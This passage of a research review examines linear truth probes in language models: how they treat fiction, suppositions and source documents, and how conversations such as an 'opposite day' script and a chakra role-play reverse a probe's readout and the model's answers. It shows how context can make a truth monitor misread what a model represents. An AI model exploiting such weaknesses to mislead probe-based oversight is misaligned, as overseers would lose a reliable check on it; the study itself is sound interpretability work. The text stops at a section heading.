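Measuring the angle between two probes might seem a simpler way to find out what they share. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Between most pairs of these probes it is close to 0, even for pairs that transfer almost perfectly. Most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary in the data, so the probes' weights there have little effect on scores but a large effect on the angle. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much it varies:

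$$\text{similarity} = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test set activations. The corrected measure accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity accounts for 56%. This is expected because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test statements. If one probe is nearly perfect on those statements, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. For the same reason, a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

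### Removing one kind of truth and keeping another

Erasing information from the activations gives stronger evidence. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from every activation and trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gave them five directions at right angles to each other, all of which separated true from false across the sets. The best direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading.

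They then did the same for smaller groups of sets. After they removed the more general truth directions, definitions, empirical facts and fiction still had several in common, although the main text and the appendix give different numbers. Once they removed these too, each set still had directions of its own, which worked well on that set and little better than chance on the others. Fiction therefore shares more directions with ordinary facts than the few common to all the sets, and it also has some of its own.

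In a second experiment, they used a method called LEACE, which changes the activations just enough that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in one chosen set. They then trained new probes on the other sets. Each probe still classified its own kind of statement perfectly, but often failed on some of the remaining kinds and succeeded on others. Erasing fictional truth therefore leaves factual truth readable. Researchers can probably build a probe that separates true factual statements from false ones and is unaffected by what is true in a famous story.

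Such a probe still wouldn't detect actual truth. It would give no information about whether Peter Pan can fly, and it wouldn't mark fictional statements as false or as fiction. The experiment also doesn't show how the probe would treat a novel's false claim about a real event. That claim is fictional in one sense and empirical in another, so the erasure may or may not affect it.

Ying and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions to find out whether the model uses any of these directions. They compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one set made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one (an average rise of 0.05 in the log ratio), and steering with the general direction made it about 7% less likely (an average fall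 of 0.07).

The specific directions mostly worked by making the wrong answer less likely, and they had the most effect where the model already gave the right answer a much higher probability. The comparison favoured the specific directions because all the questions were factual and the general direction came partly from data on flattery. The effects were too small to change many answers. The results give some reason to think that the model uses narrower directions when it recalls facts, but they don't show that it doesn't use a more general one. The experiment included no questions about fiction.

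### What fictional statements can settle

If statements that are true in a story score like statements that are true in reality, a high score doesn't establish that a statement is actually true. A monitor that relies on the shared direction would give much the same reading for statements about Frodo's journey as for statements about the chromosome count. It is less clear what the transfer to fiction implies for statements from a novel that contradicts reality.

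In the earlier notation, a probe's score is α*f* + β*r* + *b*, where *f* is truth in the frame and *r* is actual truth. *f* is +1 for "Peter Pan can fly" and −1 for "Peter Pan cannot fly". Neither sentence has an *r*, because Peter Pan doesn't exist. If the missing term contributes the same amount to both scores, only α can make them differ. Good transfer to fiction then requires α to be positive, but is compatible with any value of β.

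Suppose one probe has α = 0.5 and β = 1.4, while another has α = 1.4 and β = 0.5. Both rank the two claims about Peter Pan correctly. But after the hoax novel, leaving out the constant *b*, the first scores the claim about the film set at −0.9 and the second scores it at +0.9. So the objection that statements about Peter Pan never contradict reality is correct as far as conflicts are concerned.

The transfer could also occur with α at zero. Lewis reads "Peter Pan can fly" as having a tacit prefix, and "in the story, Peter Pan can fly" is actually true. If the model fills in the prefix, a probe for actual truth should rank the fictional statements correctly. The request "Please tell me a fact" encourages this reading, because a fact about Peter Pan can only be a fact about the stories. The transfer does rule out a probe for whether each sentence is literally true of the world, because the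 world has no Peter Pan to check either sentence against.

### Where fiction lies among facts and inventions

AUROC within the fictional set also doesn't measure whether fictional truths score as high as factual ones or lie somewhere else. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, an early version of *Epistemic Familiarity*, tested this in sixteen open models. They compared true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings with fictional statements ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and with invented ones, which used names generated by a program ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

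The distance between two groups is how far, on average, one would have to shift the activation values of one group to match those of the other. The table gives each group's distance from true statements, averaged over the sixteen models. The last row is a control made of random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations.

| Compared with true statements | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
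|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Invented | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Random numbers | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

False statements are the closest to true ones, followed by invented statements. Fictional statements lie several times further away, and in two of the three subjects further than random numbers. This is compatible with the good transfer Ying and colleagues found, because truth accounts for little of the variation in activations. Fictional statements as a group can be far from factual ones in other respects, while the difference between true and false fictional statements still points in the same direction as it does for factual statements.

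Dies and colleagues attribute the gap to the contexts in which these names appeared in the training data. The names themselves may also contribute, because pairs of adjacent letters follow nearly the same statistics in true, false and invented statements but not in fictional ones. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since the letter statistics differ least for cities, where the distance in activations is greatest. The distance shows that models represent familiar fiction differently from fact, but not that they represent it as untrue.

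In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues tested how easily the line between "true" and "not true" can be redrawn. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false, fictional and invented ones, then retrained it on the same activations with either the fictional or the invented statements relabelled as true. They counted how often the probe's classification of actually true statements changed. Relabelling the invented statements changed about 5% of these classifications for cities, 12% for medicines and 41% for word meanings. Relabelling the fictional statements changed about 1% for cities, 1% for medicines and under 10% for word meanings.

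For cities, there were 1,752 invented statements and only 700 fictional ones, so relabelling the invented ones was bound to have more influence. For medicines, the counts were closer, at 1,000 and 804, but the effects still differed almost tenfold. A model has no stored knowledge about the invented city Norminsk, and its activations for a statement about it resemble those for a real claim about a city. The probe can therefore hardly classify that statement as true without changing how it classifies statements about real cities. Activations for fictional statements are far enough from those for real claims that the probe can fit either label.

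Whether a truth direction includes fiction is therefore partly the researcher's choice. Two linear probes can agree on nearly all true factual statements even though one counts fictional statements as true and the other counts them as untrue. This also holds when the first probe counts fictional statements as true only if they are correct in their story, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas". The activations therefore contain enough information to tell well-known fiction from fact. This is weaker evidence that they would for a new novel about the Moon landing, because its sentences are about real people and places and have no unfamiliar or fictional names to mark them as fiction.

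### Asking whether a statement is correct

The direction also depends on what the model has been told to do. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two formats were almost at right angles. Several differently worded questions gave directions close to each other.

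The results of Ying and colleagues show that the angle between two probes can mislead, so the transfer test is more informative. Probes fitted to bare statements lost a lot of accuracy on statements with the question at some layers and little at others. Adding the question also made some directions transfer better to other kinds of statement. At layer 25, probes for single sums transferred to simple facts with an average AUROC of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes for sums with two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

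Poulis and colleagues checked whether any extra words would have the same effect. A nonsense sentence ("Green table running bright.") and the neutral instruction "Read the following sentence" also changed the direction, but less, and didn't improve transfer from sums to facts. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. But when the researchers kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements.

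One explanation is that the model evaluates a statement differently, or more fully, at a position where it is about to give a verdict. This would fit the idea that models store values and compute a verdict only when one is needed, though the probes also find a usable truth signal at the end of bare statements. Results from a probe at the end of a story sentence may therefore not apply at the point where someone asks a question about that sentence. The study included no fiction, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

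### Why a truth direction would arise

In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a truth direction arises because true statements occur together, which is also relevant to fiction. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in most examples and random in the rest. A model that detects a wrong first attribute can therefore predict that the second will be random too.

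Suppose 99% of examples are correct and there are 512 attributes, as in one of the paper's main settings. A model that ignores the first attribute should always give the correct second one a probability of about 0.99. A model that detects an error in the first should give it only 1 in 512. Detecting errors lowers the average loss by about 0.08 bits per example, and would lower it by as much as one bit if half the examples were wrong. The smaller reduction is still enough for training to produce the truth direction, which appeared abruptly after about 7,500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for memorising the facts.

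The mechanism compares what the model has stored with what it reads. When the model reads "France's capital", it retrieves Paris and then subtracts the attribute the text gives. If the text also gives Paris, the two cancel and leave a short vector. If it gives Rome, the remaining vector is long. The model then rescales every vector to the same length, as transformers do throughout. After a match, this enlarges the part of the vector that carries the next prediction, so the model becomes more confident. After a mismatch, it becomes less confident. The rescaling also makes true and false examples linearly separable, which they weren't before.

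Real models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences raised its probability again. The evidence that false claims cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, pairs of event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label means that the event did not happen, which an accurate article can also report.

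In the toy model, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that usually goes with its subject in the training text. By that standard, it is true that Frodo carried the One Ring, because texts about Frodo nearly always describe him as carrying it. The account therefore predicts that correct statements about famous fiction should score as true, which is what Ying and colleagues found. It also suggests why probes have trouble with invented names such as Norminsk, for which the model has no stored location to compare with the text. Simply comparing stored and stated attributes would wrongly score "Paris is not in France" as true, because the names match. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues make a similar error.

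A consistent novel that contradicts known facts is a harder case than the toy model's false examples. Those examples are random, so once the toy model has detected an error, the best it can do is spread probability across the possible continuations. In the hoax novel, three chapters about a film set make it likely that the next mention of the landing will involve a film set too, and a model that only classed the text as false would predict this badly. Training on a lot of fiction should therefore reward a model for tracking what the text has established as well as facts about the world.

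If so, a novel's claim that the landing took place on a film set might score as false at first, because it conflicts with the stored fact, and as true some chapters later, because it agrees with everything in the chapters since. The experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues can't test this, because their sequences contain just two claims, about separately chosen subjects. A false context therefore never establishes anything that a later claim could agree with.

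## Premises, suppositions and source documents

A text can contain the sentence "four children are playing in some water" for different reasons. A witness may be reporting it, someone may be asking the reader to suppose it, or it may come from a document that an editor is using to check a summary. In each case, a competent reader will agree that "the children are wet" follows, but only the witness's report gives the reader a reason to think that any actual children are wet.

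Call the sentence about the water *Q* and the claim that the children are wet *H*. A reader who has not seen *Q* gives *H* some probability, P(*H*). Reading *Q* lets them work out the probability of *H* given *Q*. Whether they should then adopt this as their own assessment of *H* depends on the role of *Q*:

| Role of Q | Verdict on H while the text applies | Own assessment of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
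| Evidence from a reliable source | probably true | higher than before |
| Supposition | true under the supposition | unchanged |
| Source document | supported by the document | unchanged |

A newspaper article can play two roles at once, because it is evidence about the world and also the standard for its own summary.

A truth probe applied to *H* right after *Q* could give a high score in all three rows, so a rise in the score doesn't show which role the model gave to *Q*. To find out, researchers would have to measure *H* again once the supposition or the document no longer applies, which the probing studies so far have not done.

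### Premises that the text calls correct or incorrect

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies the premises that are closest to evidence. Some prompts contain an instruction to imagine looking at a picture, a description of the picture labelled correct or incorrect, and finally a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". These prompts include no actual picture. Other prompts contain a school science question, premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", and one of the possible answers as the hypothesis. The premises support the right answer and conflict with the wrong one.

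The researchers kept each hypothesis fixed and varied the text before it. They affirmed the premises, denied them, replaced them with unrelated sentences or random letters, or removed them. They tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). They trained some probes on hypotheses without premises and others on hypotheses after affirmed premises. The table shows the average probability that the hypotheses are true, according to logistic regression probes on the smaller Llama, each at its most accurate layer.

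| Prompts | Probe's training data | Supported hypothesis, premise affirmed | Supported hypothesis, premise denied | Contradicted hypothesis, premise denied | Contradicted hypothesis, premise affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science | with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
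| Pictures | with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Even probes trained without premises were affected by them. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance without being affected by the premises. So these probes never recovered a context-free P(*H*) once the model had read *Q*. The model might still represent one, but the science prompts can't reveal it, because their premises never support a wrong answer.

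Denying a premise made a large difference in the science prompts but very little in the picture prompts. After the text had rejected the description of a picture, the hypotheses that the description supported still averaged 0.81. This is strange, because a model has more reason to ignore a denial and rely on its own judgement when the premise is about New York's location, which it knows, than when it describes a picture that it can't see.

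Part of the reason may be a known flaw in the picture dataset, where the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label. Schouten and colleagues think this affected the logistic regression probes. But a mass-mean probe trained with premises hardly responded to denial either (0.86 against 0.79). A model may also reasonably treat a rejected description as roughly right but wrong in some detail. Whatever the cause, content that a text explicitly rejects can still raise the score of statements that follow from it, so it would be risky to assume that calling something fiction prevents this.

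Irrelevant context also had a large effect. For each hypothesis, the researchers divided the change caused by an unrelated premise *q′* by the change caused by the affirmed relevant premise *q*⁺:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q^+) - p(h)|}$$

If the relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.65, the error is 0.5, the ratio of the second change to the first. The average error was often close to 1 for probes trained without premises, even when the "premise" consisted of random letters. It fell to between 0.4 and 0.8 for probes trained with premises. The ratio counts rises and falls alike, so a high error doesn't imply that nonsense consistently pushes hypotheses towards "true". The high errors aren't only a defect of the probes, because they were again about 1 or higher when the researchers used the probabilities that the model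 itself gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect".

A study that compares a probe's scores before and after a story therefore needs a control text of similar length. Without one, a change in the scores could be due to what the story says or just to having any text come first.

Instruction tuning also made the later layers of OLMo much more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more inclined to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If so, the assistants people use may be more likely than their base models to represent a text's claims as true.

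### Moving a premise towards "false"

These results could come from a model that works out the truth of *H* in some other way and only then places it on the truth direction. To test this, Schouten and colleagues intervened on the premises in layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama. They moved the activations of the word "correct" after each affirmed premise, and of the full stop, towards "false" along a probe's direction. They shifted them by the distance between the average true and the average false statement, then applied the same probe to the hypothesis.

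Supported hypotheses became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. As in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment, the direction from logistic regression had less effect than the one from the difference of averages. The model thus seems to use its representation of whether a premise is true to compute what follows from it. The probabilities came from a probe rather than the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the model's output changes.

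It also leaves open how models represent suppositions, because the prompts describe every premise as either correct or incorrect. To reason under a supposition, a model has to treat the supposed sentence as true for the purpose of the inference. The results are consistent with two ways of doing this. The model might place the sentence at the "true" end of the same direction, in which case it would need some other signal to stop the conclusion from counting as actually true. Or it might keep suppositions off that direction altogether and draw the inference by other means.

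### How far a context turns a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of context on the direction itself. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which tell the model to support or to refute the statement, with or without a relevant context. They took the activation just before the model's first output token and subtracted the activation for the false completion from that for the true one. This gives a truth vector *v*<sub>c</sub> with context and another, *v*<sub>n</sub>, without. Two quantities compare them:

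$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\|v_c\|\,\|v_n\|} \qquad m = \frac{\|v_c\|^2}{\|v_n\|^2}$$

The angle θ is 0° if the context leaves the direction unchanged, 90° if the two directions are unrelated, and 180° if the context reverses the direction. The relative magnitude *m* is above 1 if the context moves the two activations further apart. It is a ratio of squared lengths, so an *m* of 1.34 means the vector is about 16% longer.

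The four datasets cover fact-checking, film synopses, corporate lobbying, and questions with a context that agrees or conflicts with what models have learned. In all four models, the angle starts near 90°, falls sharply, and then levels off or rises again.

| Model | Angle stays high until layer | Smallest angle near layer | Peak of m near layer | m in the final layer, across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
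| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 15 | 15–20 | 1.01–1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 9 | 15 | 10–15 | 0.85–1.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–16 | 20–25 | 22 | 0.98–1.13 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 14–16 | 20–25 | 17–19 | 0.95–1.26 |

The right angles in early layers probably mean little. Probes classify truth poorly there, and two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to 90° apart.

In the later layers, the angle rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen when the context contradicted what the models had learned, and also for political fact-checks. Contradicting contexts consistently turned the vector further than agreeing ones. Adarsh and colleagues also compared the relevant contexts with five irrelevant ones, from random letters to contexts that belonged to other statements. In Llama's final layer, a contradicting context turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than the irrelevant ones did. An agreeing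 context turned it at most 2.5 degrees further, and sometimes 10 degrees less, but lengthened it more than any irrelevant context did. In the two smaller models, relevant and irrelevant contexts differed mostly in their effect on the vector's length.

θ and *m* measure how a context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. They can't establish that a contradicting text changes what the model takes to be true. For a true statement, the truth vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation. For a false statement, it is the same difference with the sign reversed. The sign is the same with and without context, so it cancels out of both θ and *m*, and both would be the same if every truth label in the data were wrong.

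Separate probes classified truth from these activations, best in the middle layers, which gives the name "truth vector" some support. But the angle correlated only weakly with changes in the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". The results show that models process contradicting contexts differently from agreeing ones, but not whether a model adopts the contradicting claim, rejects it, or only detects the conflict.

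### Claims checked against a source text

Checking a summary means judging whether the source document supports it. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates claims supported by a source text from "contextual hallucinations", claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. They gave a model the source followed by a continuation and trained a linear probe on the model's activation at the final full stop. The continuation can come from a different model.

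On two sets of news summaries, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported with the share of unsupported sentences that the probe flags. The probe lost little accuracy when trained on one set and tested on the other.

These scores leave some doubt about what the probe detects. A language model wrote the unsupported sentences on instructions to add a made-up detail, so most of them are presumably false in reality as well as absent from the article. They may also share a style. The researchers therefore built a harder set, ContraTales, whose stories end with a sentence that contradicts them, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. The characters are invented, so there is no actual truth about them for a probe to detect. The probe scored 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version,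 while a measure of word overlap with the story scored 0.66. The activations therefore do indicate whether a sentence is consistent with the document, though a linear probe detects this much less reliably than the news results suggest. Training the 9-billion-parameter model further on 1,000 consistent stories raised the probe's score from 0.75 to 0.89.

The direction also affects what a model writes. O'Neill and colleagues added it at the start of generation while Gemma-2-2B summarised news articles. Steering strongly towards "unsupported" produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries. Steering equally strongly the other way reduced this to 35%, but 84% of those summaries were repetitive. When the researchers ran a probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages that scored as most supported were also very repetitive. A sentence that copies its source is always faithful to it, so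 the direction may partly measure how much of a text is new, although the ContraTales result indicates that this is not all it measures.

Unlike the hoax novel, the news articles and invented stories weren't designed to contradict well-known facts. So the experiment doesn't test whether a judgment about what is true according to the document stays separate from a judgment about what is actually true when the two conflict.

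### What models do with "if"

Tests of how language models handle suppositions have mostly looked at the models' answers. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023), Li, Yu and Ettinger adapted sentences from experiments on human readers. After "If cats were vegetarians", the answer that fits is that families would feed cats cabbages. Without that supposition, it is fish. The study also included a version that returns to the actual world with the words "In reality". The table gives the share of items for which GPT-3 preferred the answer that fits the supposition.

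| Text before the choice | Generated sentences | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No supposition | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| Supposition | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Supposition, then "In reality" | 28.0% | 56.2% |

The difference between the first and last rows roughly measures leakage, the rise in answers about the actual world that fit the supposition. It is about 13 points for the generated sentences and 37 for the hand-written ones. The two rows are worded slightly differently, so the comparison isn't exact. "In reality" had almost no effect on GPT-2's answers. Li and colleagues conclude that most of their models responded mainly to single words, so that "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely in any nearby sentence. GPT-3 did better, but the distance between the two words still affected its answers.

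A model can also treat a supposition as true because it reads it as an assertion. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) tested models on texts about invented peoples, such as the Zogloxians, so that stored facts couldn't affect the answers. One text states only that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights under certain conditions. A model asked what they fought for should reply that the text gives no answer. ChatGPT, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral all did much worse on such conditionals, and on "might have", than on plain statements. When the text gave no answer, almost 95% of ChatGPT's errors were cases where it ignored the "if", the "might" or the "not". Instructions to rely only on the text helped but didn't solve the problem.

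Recent studies have focused on the opposite error, in which stored facts interfere with reasoning from the supposition. To answer "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability with yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) got at least 90% right when the premise agreed with what they had learned, but did little better than chance when the two conflicted. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether such rain promotes the growth of cacti.

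The expected answer, yes, is correct if the premise is a supposition. If the model treats the premise as evidence, there is good reason to reject it and answer no. Some apparent failures may therefore come from misinterpreting the premise's role rather than from an inability to reason with it.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, reduced this ambiguity by telling models to reason only from the premises. Even so, average accuracy across 11 models was 72% when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. The researchers then had the models state whether the conclusion was believable before judging whether it followed, which halved the gap from 14 points to 7. Asking for the two judgments separately seems to help models keep them apart, but the improvement doesn't show whether the models represented them separately before being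 asked.

A search found no studies that probe the truth of a supposed premise or of what follows from it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) provides the nearest internal evidence. It describes a feature (a pattern in the activations that an automatic method picks out) that is active on "would have" and similar phrases. Strengthening this feature makes a model write in hypotheticals even when the prompt is "Photosynthesis is characterized by". But the feature responds most to "have" after "would", and less to "would be" or "could have", so it may track a grammatical form. To work as a frame tag for suppositions, a signal would also have to be readable at a word such as "cabbages" in a later sentence and disappear after "in reality".

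Schouten and colleagues' method could test suppositions with only small changes. The prompt, which now presents a premise as correct, could instead ask the model to suppose it. Researchers could then apply the probe to the hypothesis twice, once under the supposition and once after it ends. Moving the model's representation of the supposed premise towards "false" should change only the first probe reading. If both changed, the supposition would be affecting what the model takes to be actually true.

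## Conversations and stories that reverse the readout

A conversation, half of which the model writes, can slide into pretence without any sign like the cover of a novel or the "if" that introduces a supposition. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth probe's scores through such conversations. By the end, the probe scored false answers above true ones on the conversation's topic, but it still classified unrelated facts correctly.

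### Scoring both answers

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions are generic, about matters that a conversation shouldn't affect, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" The rest are about the topic of a particular conversation.

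The researchers ran each question once with "Yes" as the assistant's reply and once with "No". They recorded the activation at that word, so the probe could score answers the model would never have chosen. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. They chose the layer by checking how well the probe classified the other 10%, both in an empty prompt and after the conversations they planned to study.

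They summarise the result as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to a question and *a*⁻ is the other answer. The table works through two questions with invented scores, the first labelled "no" and the second "yes".

| | "Do you experience qualia?" | "Do you lack inner experience?" | Margin |
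|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 | 5.0 |
| After the conversation | −1.5 − 1.0 = −2.5 | 0.0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 | −2.0 |

Qualia are subjective conscious experiences. The probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly, but the margin becomes negative because it adds up distances and the reversal on the first question is larger.

The balance between "yes" and "no" rules out a general shift towards "yes" as the explanation. If the conversation raised the score of every "yes" by 2, the first difference would fall by 2, the second would rise by 2, and the margin would stay at 5. A shift that affects all answers equally also cancels out. Some shift of this kind occurred in the consciousness conversation, where all the answers moved towards "non-factual".

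### Opposite day

The researchers first trained the probe only on questions in an empty prompt. A script of three exchanges was enough to reverse it. In the script, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies then answer two questions wrongly, for instance placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's separation of true and false answers to other questions weakened after the first exchange and reversed over the next two. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

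The earlier formula for a probe's score, α*f* + β*r* + *b*, can describe this if *f* stands for whether an answer is the one the context calls for and *r* still stands for actual truth. The two agree in an empty prompt, but on opposite day *f* is the reverse of *r*, so each question contributes 2(β − α) to the margin. This is negative if the probe gives more weight to what the context calls for than to actual truth.

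Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions, still labelled by actual truth, and refitted the probe so that it could no longer rely on the expected answer. The results below come from this refitted probe unless stated otherwise.

### Two conversations that reverse the probe

One of the two main test conversations is an excerpt from a published exchange about a model's consciousness, from Shanahan and Singler's *Existential conversations with large language models* (2024). The other is a role-play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the supposed energy centres of the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. The researchers replaced the original model's name with Gemma's and replayed the text as though Gemma had produced the assistant's side.

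In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The original probe gave similar results to the refitted one, so training on opposite day had done little to prevent the reversal. The results were also much the same when the researchers gave Gemma the human side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies. The reversal began at about layers 24 to 26, where the probe first became reliable, and continued through the later layers.

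The model's own answers changed too. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

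After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong. The probe's readout had changed in the same direction as the answers, so it wasn't detecting a hidden disagreement with them. Accuracy also fell by almost 27 points on identity questions, which count as generic. That isn't surprising after a conversation in which the model calls itself a god, but it means the effect can spread to questions the researchers had expected to be unaffected.

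The consciousness questions are also an awkward test of actual truth, because nobody can check whether Gemma experiences qualia. Their labels mostly match Gemma's answers about itself in an empty prompt, so they are closer to default belief. Lampinen and colleagues used the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

### The same model after a story

The stories had a much smaller effect. In these prompts, the user asks for a science-fiction story, the model's reply is the story, and the user then asks a question. One story is about a civilisation inside the sun, and the other is about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name. Gemini 2.5, another Google model, drafted both, and the researchers edited them.

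The readout hardly changed after the story about the sun. It changed somewhat more after the story about the conscious model, but still much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt their representations more when a conversation implies that they have played a role than when the pretence is explicit.

This is encouraging for the hoax novel, because a probe can still rank actually true answers above false ones when the model's context contains a long text, nominally its own, that contradicts its default beliefs. But the result doesn't show that the readout always tracks default belief. Once the story is over, a plain question from the user is most naturally about the actual world, so a readout that follows the active frame would give the same result. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the role the model is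 playing. Asking "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?" would distinguish between the two possibilities, since "yes" should score as true if the readout follows the frame.

The stories differ from the conversations in more than the label "science fiction". Each story is a single reply about invented characters, whereas the conversations have many turns in which the model makes claims about itself or the world in its own voice. The topics also differ, except that one story and one conversation are both about a conscious language model. In the prompt for the story about the sun, nobody on Earth knows about the civilisation, so an ordinary person in that story would answer questions about the sun just as an ordinary person in reality would.

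Two stories and a handful of conversations are too few to tell which of these differences matters. A closer comparison would put the chakra dialogue, word for word, into a story the user requested. If the readout stayed stable there but reversed in the original conversation, the likely reason would be that the story is explicitly fictional.

### Arguments, corrections and smaller models

The readout can also change quickly in both directions. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the readout for questions about consciousness alternated with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows. However, the role always changes with the most recent message, so the readout could instead depend on which side had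 just spoken.

They also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user tells the model it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its responses, and the model criticises them. The margin for the chakra questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers but didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The margin can therefore change without the answers changing.

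The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may be more susceptible, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. The opposite-day script also reversed the readout in Qwen3 14B, which is from another developer. But Qwen answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty prompt, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for testing the conversations on it. The evidence that conversations cause reversals therefore comes only from Gemma models.

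### Steering that changes sign

The probe reads the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". The answer is already in the text at that point, so changing the activation can't show whether it would have influenced the answer. For their steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether "yes" or "no" is correct.

In an empty prompt, pushing the activation along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no". For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation. So steering that works in one long conversation may have the opposite effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't test whether the representation the probe reads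 has any causal role, because the steering uses a different direction and position from the probe. They also haven't established what mechanism produces the reversals.

### A changed assessment, a role or a misfit probe

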